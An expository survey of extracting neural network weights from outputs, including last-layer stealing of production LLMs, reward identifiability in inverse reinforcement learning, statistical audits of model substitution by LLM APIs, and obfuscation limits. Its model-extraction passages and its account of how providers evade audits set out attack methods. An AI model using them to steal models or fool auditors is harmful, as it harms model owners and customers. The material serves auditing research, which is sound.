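Observers who see only a label learn less. If a classifier assigns the label "yes" whenever a network's output is positive, doubling the output changes no label. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) therefore aims to recover the network's function up to an unknown positive factor. Labels can also hide more than this factor. The function f above is positive exactly when x is between 0 and 2, and so is ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 4/3), which peaks at a different point. With more input variables, the boundary between the labels can bend, and the bends give the observer more information. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) questions whether the work needed to recover a network from labels grows only polynomially.

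### The last layer of a language model

Part of a large language model can be recovered because its last layer is simple. For each prompt, the earlier layers produce a list of h numbers, the *hidden state* g. The last layer multiplies g by a matrix W to give one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than h. In the smallest LLaMA model, h is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

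Suppose a model has hidden width h = 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens, with scores g₁, g₂ and g₁ + g₂. The third score is always the sum of the other two, so every list of scores lies in the same plane. Once an observer has seen two lists that are not multiples of each other, every later list is a linear combination of them. In the same way, the lists from a model with hidden width h span at most h dimensions, however many tokens it has. An observer who collects slightly more than h lists can count the dimensions.

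Carlini and colleagues tested this on open models. For one with a hidden width of 2,048, they estimated 2,047, plus or minus one. They also found that OpenAI's closed models ada and babbage had widths of 1,024 and 2,048, which OpenAI confirmed. The calculation requires the full lists of scores, or enough other output to reconstruct them, and OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to make this harder.

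GPT-2 Small has a width of 768, but the count came to 757 because its hidden states effectively use only 757 dimensions. The count is therefore a lower limit on the width. A wider network could always produce the same scores while leaving some dimensions unused.

The score lists also reveal W, up to an unknown linear transformation. For any invertible h × h matrix G,

Wg = (WG)(G⁻¹g),

so a model with last layer WG and hidden states G⁻¹g gives the same scores. In the tiny model, the hidden state (3, 2) gives the scores 3, 2 and 5. Another model could have the hidden state (1, 2) for the same prompt and calculate its scores as g₁ + g₂, g₂ and g₁ + 2g₂, which are again 3, 2 and 5. For the LLaMA model, W has about 131 million entries and G has about 17 million, so the scores determine all but about an eighth of the matrix's degrees of freedom.

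Carlini and colleagues also show that about half of the unknown numbers in G can in principle be determined if the model *normalises* its hidden states, giving them all the same length. Khilar (2026) explains in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* that vectors of equal length lie on a sphere, which multiplying by W turns into an ellipsoid. An observer who fits an ellipsoid to the scores can reject any candidate for W that implies hidden states of unequal length. In the tiny model, normalised hidden states lie on a circle, so a candidate that implies they lie on an oval must be wrong.

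Rotations and reflections keep every length the same, so the observer can't rule them out. A model could apply such a transformation, called an *orthogonal matrix*, to its hidden states and undo it in the last layer without changing the scores for any prompt, so no further queries could help. For the LLaMA model, this leaves about 8.4 million numbers undetermined, half as many as before. Khilar recovered the last layer of a toy model with h = 64 up to an orthogonal matrix, with only rounding error. Each score list supplies one equation for the ellipsoid, which has h(h + 1)/2 unknowns, or 2,080 for the toy model and about 8.4 million for h = 4,096.

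Knowing how companies store their models could narrow this further. Many store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, and most rotations of W would produce numbers that don't fit this format. Carlini and colleagues suggest that an observer could in principle use the format to recover nearly the exact matrix, although the search is NP-hard in general. Even then, the order of the hidden coordinates would remain unknown, because changing it only rearranges the stored values.

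### Beneath the last layer

Khilar then asks what the scores reveal about the layer below. In another toy model, eight numbers determine a vector of 64, which passes through a layer of 32 tanh units and normalisation. The resulting hidden states span 40 dimensions, so the usual count gives 40. But they lie on an eight-dimensional curved surface, just as a circle is a one-dimensional curve that spans a two-dimensional plane. Khilar estimated the surface's dimension at seven to eight by examining small patches of it. The gap between 8 and 40 is a sign of the nonlinear layer, which the usual count alone would not show.

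The record leaves most of that layer's weights undetermined. The layer's first matrix has 2,048 weights, but the vectors entering it vary in only 8 of 64 directions. The observer can't learn how the matrix acts on the other 56 directions, which account for 1,792 of the weights. The number of units is also uncertain, since the model could contain two extra units that always cancel each other out.

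Khilar argues that the attack stops at one layer because of this lack of information, not for lack of a clever method. The examples prove this only for the toy model. A real transformer has many layers and a much wider range of inputs, and Khilar leaves open how much of such a model its outputs could determine.

### Rewards inferred from behaviour

A similar problem arises in *inverse reinforcement learning*, where an observer tries to infer what an agent wants from what it does. The agent moves between states by choosing actions, and a *reward function* assigns a value to each move. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state. An optimal policy earns the highest expected total reward, where each reward is multiplied by a discount γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. Here the policy is the complete input-output record, and the observer tries to infer the reward function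 from it, as one might try to infer a network's weights from its outputs.

Suppose a robot can wait at its starting point or walk through a hall to the kitchen, where its task ends. With γ = 0.9, the following two reward functions produce the same behaviour.

| Move | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wait at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Start to hall | 0 | 4.5 |
| Hall to kitchen | 10 | 5 |
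| Hall back to start | 0 | −5 |

Walking to the kitchen is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the first reward function and 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 under the second. Going to the hall and back is worth 0 under both. The robot will always head straight for the kitchen in either case, so nobody watching could tell whether it values the hall.

This is an example of *potential shaping*, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state s, with 0 for states that end the task, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here Φ is 5 for the hall and 0 elsewhere. Along any route, these additions cancel except for a constant that depends only on the starting state. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

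Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) describe this ambiguity in general terms in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Let F(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, such as the set of optimal policies. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ belong to the same group if F(R₁) = F(R₂). These groups partition the set of all reward functions, so each function belongs to exactly one group. Unlimited data can identify the group that contains the true reward function, but not the function itself.

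Which reward functions can be told apart depends on the kind of data. Suppose people compare pairs of routes and always choose the one with the higher total reward. Their choices show only the order of the totals. If people make more mistakes when the totals are close, the error rate also shows how far apart the totals are. In one standard model, people choose the better route 73 per cent of the time when the totals differ by 1, and 88 per cent of the time when they differ by 2. With unlimited data, noisy choices can therefore be more informative than perfect ones, but only if the mistakes follow the assumed pattern.

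The assumed link between rewards and behaviour can be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most methods treat people as roughly optimal planners with a constant discount rate, while studies of human behaviour suggest otherwise. The set of reward functions that fit the data may then not contain the true one, as with a wrong hypothesis class.

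### When the ambiguity is harmless

An observer doesn't need to resolve an ambiguity that makes no difference to the intended use. Let F(R) be the data that a reward function R produces, and let U(R) be whatever the observer wants to calculate from R. According to Skalse and colleagues, the ambiguity is harmless if F(R₁) = F(R₂) always implies U(R₁) = U(R₂), meaning that all the reward functions that fit the data give the same answer.

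Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for reaching four states. Subtracting 1 from each reward and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and an agent with these rewards would behave identically in every environment. Amin and Singh regard the difference as a choice of units, which is correct for predicting behaviour. But the difference matters if an engineer modifies the inferred rewards, for instance by subtracting a penalty of 0.5 for reaching the fourth state. On the first scale, the fourth state is still the best, with 3.5 against 3 for the third. On the second scale, it drops to 0.5, and the third state becomes the best with 2/3.

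Two agents that behave identically in one environment can behave differently when it changes. Suppose pressing a button leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability, and walking away is worth 4. An agent that values A at 10 and B at 0 expects 5 from the button, as does an agent that values A at 0 and B at 10, so both press it. If the button is later rewired so that it always leads to A, the first agent still presses it and the second walks away.

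Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result for rewards that depend on where an action leads. If the new environment changes the probabilities of where an action leads, then for any number, some reward function fits the old data and gives that action that expected reward in the new environment. In the button example, A could be worth any amount v as long as B is worth 10 − v.

The size of the change matters if the observer can assume a limit on the rewards. Suppose the rewiring only raises the probability of A from 50 to 51 per cent. The expected reward from pressing the button is then 4.9 + 0.02v. For this to fall to 0, A would have to be worth −245 and B 255. If the observer knows that every outcome is worth between −20 and 20, the expected reward must lie between 4.7 and 5.3, so both agents will still press the button.

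Watching the agent in several environments also helps. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose any environment on a fixed set of states needs only a few well-chosen ones to recover the reward function up to its units. The observer still cannot rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything, because an indifferent agent could behave exactly like one with real preferences.

For a neural network, the condition likewise depends on the use. Any equivalent network is enough for predicting the outputs. Explaining how the outputs arise requires more, and even the weights may allow several explanations. Someone who intends to train the network further also has to know which of the equivalent networks it is.

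The networks ReLU(x) and 0.1·ReLU(10x), each with one ReLU unit, give the same output for every input. Suppose a developer trains both on a single example with input 1 and target output 2. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to its influence on the error. With a step size of 0.01 on half the squared error, both weights in the first network rise from 1 to 1.01, and its output for the input 1 becomes 1.02. In the second network, the input weight barely changes, but the output weight doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, so the output becomes 2.00.

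## Testing whether a served language model has been changed

A customer may want to know whether a company still serves the language model it advertises. Different weights would be acceptable to the customer if they gave the same outputs. But the company can cut costs by sending requests to a smaller model, or by *quantizing* the advertised one, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. It may also train the model further, add hidden instructions (a *system prompt*) or change how its software picks each token.

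An auditor might claim that the service's replies differ from the reference model's, that any difference is below a stated size, or that the company made a particular kind of change. Each claim needs different evidence, and most published tests provide evidence only for the first.

### Comparing two sets of replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, test for a difference in four steps:

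1. The auditor chooses some prompts and collects the same number of replies from the reference model and the service, using the same settings.
2. The auditor compares replies to the same prompt in pairs and counts the positions where both have the same token. If each word is one token, "the cat sat" and "the dog sat" score 2.
3. The auditor averages these scores for pairs of reference replies, pairs of service replies, and pairs with one of each. The *maximum mean discrepancy* is the first average plus the second, minus twice the third.
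4. The auditor concludes that the service differs if this distance is above a threshold that chance alone would rarely exceed.

Suppose there is one prompt and each reply is a single token. The reference returns "yes" 50 per cent of the time and the service 80 per cent, and both otherwise return "no". Two reference replies match 50 per cent of the time, two service replies match 68 per cent, and a reference reply matches a service reply 50 per cent. The distance is 0.5 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. It would be zero if both returned "yes" equally often.

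Even identical models give slightly different samples, so the auditor needs to know how large a distance chance can produce. One method is to draw many pairs of samples from the reference model and measure the distance between each pair. Another is to pool all the replies, split them at random into two new sets and recalculate the distance, many times over. The threshold is the distance that only 5 per cent of these random splits exceed. If the service is unaltered, the original split between reference and service replies is equivalent to a random one, so the test raises a false alarm about 5 per cent of the time.

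This test can't detect a change from very few replies. If three reference replies are all "yes" and three service replies are all "no", 2 of the 20 possible divisions produce a distance at least this large, so a distance this large would arise by chance 10 per cent of the time. With four replies on each side, the chance falls to 2 in 70, or about 3 per cent.

Comparing replies position by position can miss some differences. If one model outputs "heads heads" or "tails tails" with equal probability, and another outputs "heads tails" or "tails heads" with equal probability, both output "heads" half the time in each position. The position-by-position distance is therefore zero, although the models never give the same reply. Counting exact matches between whole replies would detect any difference given enough samples, but a few hundred long replies may contain no exact matches.

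### Eleven of 31 services

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, either by quantizing them to several levels or by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made. They used sets of 25 prompts to have the models continue passages from Wikipedia, with replies of up to 50 tokens. With an average of 10 replies per prompt, the test's median *power*, or chance of detecting an alteration, was 77.4 per cent. The test was much less likely to detect a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights.

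The test could also detect further training, even on an unrelated subject. After a model was trained for 42 steps on computer code, the test detected a change in its continuations of Wikipedia passages more than half the time.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial *endpoints*, each of which is one model served by one company. The endpoints covered nine companies and four of Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public. Gao and colleagues counted an endpoint as different only if its replies differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of the model. By this standard, 11 of the 31 endpoints were different. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Co-author Percy Liang had co-founded one of the companies, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and reports that no provider saw the results before publication.

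The distance also estimates how large a difference is. For Perplexity's version of one small Llama model, it was about 0.03, roughly the same as between that Llama model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. That version's replies were less varied than the reference model's, which could be due to a change in the sampling settings rather than a swapped model.

### What an equivalence test needs

The 20 endpoints that passed may still have differed from Meta's weights. Suppose a reference model answers "yes" to some question 50 per cent of the time, and an altered version 52 per cent. With 250 answers and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, a standard test would detect this change only about 10 per cent of the time, so the altered version would pass almost as often as the original.

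To show that two models are nearly the same, the auditor needs an *equivalence test*. The auditor chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be acceptable, and declares the models equivalent only if the data rule out a larger one. The auditor usually checks this by calculating a 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference and seeing whether it lies entirely within the margin. If the true difference equals or exceeds the margin, the service passes at most about 5 per cent of the time.

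If 127 of 250 answers are "yes", the interval runs from 45.6 to 56.0 per cent. This shows that the service is within 10 percentage points of the reference's 50 per cent, but doesn't show that it is within 2. The auditor needs about 8,100 answers for an unaltered model to pass a 2-point test 95 per cent of the time. No finite number of answers can show that the difference is exactly zero.

For longer replies, the auditor also has to decide what to measure. Gao and colleagues' distance can be zero for very different models, so a low upper bound on it isn't enough. Total variation distance covers every difference, but bounding it can take too many samples. Suppose a reference model picks at random from a million equally likely texts, and the service picks either from the same million or from a million others. With 250 replies from each, there is a 94 per cent chance that no text appears in both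 samples, even if the two sets of texts are the same. Unless the texts themselves give some clue, the auditor then can't tell whether the total variation distance is 0 or 1.

A practical equivalence test therefore has to bound something simpler, such as the share of correct answers or refusals. The test should measure what the customer cares about directly, because the distance between replies is only a rough guide to it. On a set of programming tasks, Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two services explained about 39 per cent of the variation in their accuracy gap. Any bound also applies only to the distribution of prompts tested, so it may not cover rare triggers that those prompts missed.

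### When only some requests go to another model

A company can make a substitute model harder to detect by sending it only a share q of requests. If the company chooses these requests at random, every difference in probability is multiplied by q. Maximum mean discrepancy depends on the squares of these differences, so it is multiplied by q².

Suppose the advertised model says "yes" 50 per cent of the time and the substitute 70 per cent. The last column of the table shows how many answers it takes to tell the two apart, with a 5 per cent risk of error either way.

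| Share of requests diverted | How often the service says "yes" | Distance from the reference | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 0.08 | about 62 |
| 25% | 55% | 0.005 | about 1,100 |
| 10% | 52% | 0.0008 | about 6,800 |
| 5% | 51% | 0.0002 | about 27,000 |
| 1% | 50.2% | 0.000008 | about 680,000 |

If the company diverts only a tenth of requests to a substitute model, the auditor needs about a hundred times as many requests to detect it as under full substitution, and the company still saves a tenth of what full substitution would save. The auditor needs fewer requests if the advertised model could never have produced the substitute's replies. The earlier 3/m rule then applies, so about 30 requests give a 95 per cent chance of catching such a reply when a tenth of requests are diverted.

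Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested Gao and colleagues' method against this tactic. When an 8-bit version of a large Llama model produced a fifth of the replies, the test's power fell to about 5 per cent, the same as its false-alarm rate. On smaller models, the power stayed below 20 per cent even when the quantized version produced every reply. Both studies used similar prompts and reply lengths, so the 77.4 per cent median isn't a reliable guide to the test's power on any particular model.

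Cai and colleagues found other text-based methods no better at detecting quantization. Classifiers trained to tell original models from quantized versions were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Quantization also barely changed benchmark scores. An 8-bit version of Llama 3 70B scored 77.8 per cent on a broad knowledge test, compared with 78.2 per cent for the original. Asking models to identify themselves revealed at most the model family and developer, and a system prompt could often make a model identify itself as a different one.

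Checking that a service gives exactly the same text as a local copy is an unreliable test, even with random sampling turned off. In a trial of 100 prompts with two models on various services, the outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

A company that recognises test prompts can also answer them with the real model and use a cheaper one for all other prompts. Cai and colleagues see more promise in secure hardware that lets customers verify which model is running. In their trial, the hardware reduced throughput by less than 3 per cent under heavy use, but companies would have to adopt it.

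### A test that uses ordinary prompts

Gao and colleagues' test sends the same prompts several times, which might let the provider detect it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the service each prompt only once and uses prompts from real conversations. The auditor also collects 100 replies to each prompt from a local copy of the reference model, so the test works only for models whose weights are available.

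The auditor then scores every reply by how high the reference model ranks each of its tokens among the possible next tokens. If the service's reply scores higher than 37 of the 100 local replies to the same prompt, its rank is 0.37. If the service uses the reference model, all ranks are equally likely. Over 100 prompts, a standard statistical test can show whether the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

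Zhu and colleagues measured the power for every share of diverted requests, from none to all, and averaged the results. A test that ignored the data and raised an alarm 5 per cent of the time would score 0.05.

| Substitute model | Rank test | Maximum mean discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
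| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

Both tests essentially failed to detect the 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma. They were much better at detecting system prompts designed to remove a model's safety restrictions, where the rank test scored at least 0.858. Zhu and colleagues did not test their method against a company that knows how the method works.

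The tests can also detect differences that don't matter. When Zhu and colleagues tested a commercial service running Mistral, maximum mean discrepancy flagged it in every trial, while the rank test flagged it in only 19 per cent. The service was omitting the space at the start of each reply, which shifted the position of every character. With the space restored, maximum mean discrepancy flagged the service in only 21 per cent of trials. The original result was correct, since the outputs did differ, but it would have been wrong to accuse the company of switching models.

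### Allowing for honest differences

Companies that honestly serve the same model may use different sampling settings or repetition penalties, so an auditor who compares them all with one reference will accuse some of them unfairly. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether the replies fit any of 16 to 19 honest ways of running the advertised model. This list acts as a hypothesis class, and lengthening it reduces false alarms but makes substitution harder to detect.

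The method measures how surprising each reply would be from a local copy of the advertised model. Many honest changes make the whole batch of replies more or less surprising, so the auditor first adjusts the copy's randomness setting to match the batch. The auditor then counts the replies that still stand out and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest service would plausibly produce. For short replies from one Qwen model, the limit was 7 in 200. If a company diverts 10 per cent of requests, about 20 of the 200 replies come from the substitute, and more than a few of those must stand out to raise the alarm.

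Mei and colleagues, who work at a company, tested their own method on 26 endpoints that they classed as honest, based on the providers' published information and a short test. None triggered a false alarm more than 7 per cent of the time. When they removed the settings that discourage repetition from the list, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 27 per cent.

They then simulated companies that divert 10 per cent of requests. With 200 requests, the method's power was at least 69 per cent in 13 of 16 cases. On short replies, adapted versions of maximum mean discrepancy and the rank test had no measurable power against the main substitutes when the tests also had to allow for all the honest settings.

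The new method had trouble detecting some close relatives of the advertised model. When the substitute was the previous release of the Qwen model, served by its developer, the power on long replies was at most 7 per cent, even with a quarter of requests diverted and 400 requests in the audit.

### Watching one service over time

An auditor without a trusted copy of the model can compare a service's current replies with its earlier ones. This can reveal later changes, but not a substitution the company made before the auditor started.

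Some services report the probability of each token as well as the text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used these probabilities to monitor 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of them affected models with public weights. The researchers could not establish what had changed. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, two replied that they couldn't share details, and one of these added that it makes changes regularly.

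*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs only the model's output tokens. The test uses *border inputs*, where two or more tokens are tied as the most likely next token. At a low *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the choice is, a tiny change in the model can make one of the tied tokens much more likely than the others.

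Suppose an input gives two tokens equal scores, and a change to the model raises one score by 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 50 to 50.25 per cent, and detecting the rise takes about 430,000 answers if the risks of a false alarm and of a miss are each 5 per cent. At temperature 0.01, the probability rises to 73 per cent, and about 45 answers are enough. Chauvin and colleagues report that such inputs, called border inputs, are easy to find on most endpoints and that their method costs a thirtieth as much as existing ones. Border inputs may also react to harmless changes in software or hardware.

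### Naming the substitute

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies companies that resell access to other companies' models. In its method, an auditor asks a model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models favour different options even when asked to choose at random, so the pattern of choices acts as a fingerprint. The auditor compares the reseller's pattern with one from a trusted source, such as the developer's own service, and doesn't need the model's weights.

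The researchers ran five prompts 50 times each on 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For the four advertised models they examined most closely, the test told honest service from full substitution more than 99.5 per cent of the time. Auditing one of these four cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents, excluding the one-off cost of the reference fingerprint. But the test sometimes raised an alarm when the reseller had changed only the settings. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that an alarm alone doesn't show whether the model was substituted or the service changed in some other way.

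To identify a substitute model, the auditor collects fingerprints of other models and finds the one that best explains the reseller's answers. The same method can estimate what share of requests the reseller diverts. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes another method that does both. It starts with a pilot run to estimate how many queries the audit will need.

Several explanations can fit the same answers. Suppose the advertised model picks the number 7 in 60 per cent of its answers, while candidate substitutes B and C pick it in 20 and 40 per cent. If 7 appears in half of a reseller's answers, the reseller might be sending a quarter of requests to B or half to C. It might also be sending every request to a model that isn't on the auditor's list. More prompts can help distinguish B from C. But if the auditor assumes full substitution, the method always returns the best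 match on the list, even when the real substitute is missing. Miao and colleagues tested this part of the method by simulating answers from models on their list, so the correct model was always included.

### Comparing a model with labelled examples

*Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (Helm, Ohata and Priebe, 2026) uses the same idea to classify kinds of change. The auditor starts with models whose history is known, for example some that were trained on sensitive data and some that weren't. The auditor sends every model the same queries and converts the replies into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. These numbers are used to place the models on a map, where models that reply similarly are close together. A classifier learns which regions of the map belong to which label, then labels a new model by its position.

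Helm and colleagues tried this on three tasks. They trained 100 versions of a small Qwen model, half of them on data that included politics. They gave 100 copies of a Mistral model different system prompts, half of which contained a sentence favouring natural, time-tested advice. They also connected 120 copies of another Mistral model to a fictional company's documents and gave some access to restricted files. The classifier did better than chance on all three tasks. With 80 labelled models and about 10 well-chosen queries, it made almost no errors in detecting which models had access to restricted files.

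The choice of queries matters because some reveal nothing about a particular trait. If 70 per cent of queries are uninformative about a trait, the chance that 20 random queries all miss it is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08 per cent. If the label depends on five such traits, the chance of missing at least one is at most 0.4 per cent.

More queries can't make up for too few labelled models. In a simulation, Helm and colleagues gave each model ten yes-or-no traits and labelled it with the parity of those traits. There were 1,024 possible combinations of traits but only 100 labelled models, and the classifier performed close to chance no matter how many queries it used.

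The labels also limit what the classifier can find. Helm and colleagues' experiments always assign each new model one of two labels. If these are "neutral" and "favours natural remedies", a model whose system prompt promotes a particular bank will still get one of them. The auditor could add an "unknown" label for models far from all the examples, but this would only show that a model is unusual, and it could miss a model with an unfamiliar change that replies normally to the chosen queries. To identify the bias towards the bank, the auditor would need examples of models with that kind of bias, and queries about money.

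## What access to the internals adds

An auditor who holds the weights of both the advertised model and the served one can compare them number by number instead of running a statistical test. If every number matches and the same software runs both, the models are the same. A mismatch doesn't prove that the models behave differently, because networks with different weights can compute the same function.

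Reading the code or weights removes every limit that comes from missing evidence about the function. The code or weights determine the output on every input, including the rarest trigger, so an observer with unlimited time could compute every output. But they don't show which inputs users will send. The advantage over black-box testing in Srivastava's white-box theorem comes from a sample of those inputs, not from the internals.

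Limits from computing time also remain. Suppose a program contains a 256-bit string h and a pseudorandom generator G, which stretches 128 bits into 256. On input x, the program returns 1 if G(x) = h, and 0 otherwise. If the programmer made h by applying G to a secret password, that password makes the program return 1. If the programmer picked h by tossing coins, almost certainly no input does, because at most one 256-bit string in about 3 × 10³⁸ is an output of G. No efficient observer can tell the two kinds of string apart, by the definition of a pseudorandom generator, so someone could read the whole program and still not know whether it ever returns 1.

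### Code that reveals more than queries

An *obfuscator* rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but is hard to understand. Ideally the new code would be a "virtual black box", meaning that an efficient observer could learn from the code only what they could also learn by querying the program. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2012), having first announced the result in 2001.

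One version of the ideal fails immediately. Anyone who has the code has a working copy of the function, and for a pseudorandom function nobody could produce such a copy from queries. Barak and colleagues therefore asked for much less, namely that the code should not reveal any yes-or-no fact that queries would hide. Their proof that even this is impossible starts with two programs and two secret strings, α and β, of 128 bits each:

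- Program C returns β if its input is α, and a string of zeros otherwise.
- Program D takes the code of another program as its input. It runs that code on α for a limited time and returns 1 if the result is β, and 0 otherwise.

An observer who makes a million queries to each program has about a 6 × 10⁻³³ chance of seeing anything but zeros. Queries therefore can't show whether C is the program described or one that always returns zeros. But an observer with the code can give C's code to D as input. D returns 1 if C is the program described, and almost certainly 0 if C always returns zeros. Scrambling C's code doesn't change the result, because D only runs the code.

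The two programs can be combined into one by adding an input bit that selects between them. Anyone with the combined code can recover each program by fixing that bit at 0 or 1.

Boolean circuits need an extra step, because a circuit accepts inputs of only one length and C's scrambled code may be too long for D. Barak and colleagues design D to output an encrypted α and to carry out single logical operations on encrypted bits. The observer can then run C on the encrypted α one gate at a time, without learning α, and use D to check whether the result is β.

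If one-way functions exist, there is a family of circuits for which an observer can efficiently reconstruct a circuit's original source code from any program that computes the same function. An efficient observer who can only query the circuit can't guess a certain bit of that code noticeably better than chance.

Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived". The counterexample proves that some programs reveal more through their code than through queries, but not that every program does. For example, an observer can use 20 queries to write a program that computes a 20-bit parity, so the owner could publish that program without revealing anything that queries would not.

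### Hiding the mechanism in readable code

Barak and colleagues also proposed weaker kinds of obfuscation that their proof does not rule out. One is indistinguishability obfuscation, which an attacker used earlier to hide a trigger in a Boolean circuit. Its guarantee covers only pairs of programs with the same size and behaviour. Cryptographers are still studying candidate constructions.

This guarantee means that obfuscated code can leave the mechanism as uncertain as a complete input-output record does. In the earlier example, one box computed a parity from a table of 1,048,576 outputs and another computed it from 20 stored bits. If the owner pads the shorter program to the length of the longer one and obfuscates both, an efficient observer who reads either result can't tell which method the original used.

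C behaves differently from a program that always returns zeros, so the attack on C and D doesn't violate the guarantee. This kind of obfuscator is also known to be the best possible, meaning that it can hide any fact about a program that any other obfuscator can hide.

### The Black-Box Hypothesis

The counterexample uses programs designed so that their code reveals more than their input-output samples do. For programs in general, reading the code might add very little. Barak and colleagues made a conjecture to this effect, modelled on Rice's theorem of 1951. That theorem concerns properties that depend only on the function a program computes, such as whether the program ever returns 1. No algorithm can decide such a property for all programs, unless every program has it or none does.

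The theorem doesn't carry over directly to Boolean circuits, because some of their properties are easy to decide. For example, an analyst can run a circuit once to find out whether it returns 1 when its inputs are all zeros, though one query would answer this without the code. The conjecture, now called the *Black-Box Hypothesis*, is that whenever an efficient analyst can decide a property of the function from a circuit's code, an efficient analyst who knows only the circuit's size can decide it from queries.

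The hypothesis concerns analysts who must answer correctly for every circuit, so the self-revealing circuits do not refute it. If one-way functions exist, an analyst who needs to handle only circuits from that family can extract a secret from the code that queries would not reveal.

Nobody has proved or refuted the hypothesis. In *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*, Chapman and Williams (2021) explain that a proof would be hard to find because it would also prove that P is not equal to NP. Deciding from queries alone whether a circuit ever returns 1 can require trying every input. If P equalled NP, an analyst with the code could decide this efficiently, and the hypothesis would be false.

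Chapman and Williams prove the hypothesis for some very weak analysts, such as circuits with a fixed number of layers. Suppose such an analyst could decide a property that one circuit has and another lacks. For any string of bits y, one can write a circuit that computes the parity of y, then behaves like the first circuit if the parity is 1 and like the second if it is 0. The analyst would reveal the parity of y by deciding whether this new circuit has the property. But shallow circuits of moderate size cannot compute parity, so no such analyst can exist.

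These analysts are so weak that they can't even work out what a given circuit returns on the all-zeros input, so the result has little bearing on a person with a computer. A more relevant result concerns analysts that are themselves circuits of moderate size, and properties that depend only on how many inputs make a circuit return 1. Chapman and Williams derive from earlier work that the code gives such analysts no general advantage over queries for these properties if and only if no such analyst can decide whether an arbitrary circuit ever returns 1. Most computer scientists believe that none can.

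All these results are about analysts who must handle every possible circuit. An auditor usually has one particular network that nobody designed to be unreadable, and is allowed to answer "don't know".

### Bounds over all inputs

An observer who knows a network's weights can bound its output without sampling it. In the earlier network with two ReLU units, f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1), the first unit contributes a slope of at most 1 in magnitude and the second at most 2, so the slope of f must lie between −3 and 3. An observer with only samples has to assume a limit on the slope.

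An exact bound takes more work. For inputs from 0 to 3, the first unit is active throughout and the second becomes active at 1. The output is x up to that point and 2 − x after it, so it stays between −1 and 1 for every input in the range, whatever distribution the inputs come from. This calculation was easy because there were only two cases. A network with 300 ReLU units could have as many as 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

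*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) classifies questions of this kind by their worst-case difficulty.

| Question about a ReLU network with known weights | What the answer depends on | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output stay within given limits? | Every input in a range | co-NP-complete |
| Do two networks compute the same function? | Every input | co-NP-complete |
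| Is the output unaffected by a private part of the input? | Every pair of inputs that differ only in that part | co-NP-complete |
| Is there one trigger that works on every input? | Some trigger, and then every input | One level higher |
| Can a fault in the weights make the output unsafe? | Some set of weights and some input | At least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution |

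For a co-NP-complete question, a violation is easy to check once found, but nobody knows an efficient way to prove in all cases that none exists.

Finding a trigger is harder because it involves two searches, one over possible triggers and one over the inputs each trigger must work on. If a trigger can take any of 16 values at each of 50 positions, there are about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ possible triggers, and confirming that one of them works on every input is co-NP-complete. Wurm proves that a polynomial number of ordinary robustness checks can't replace the search over triggers, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

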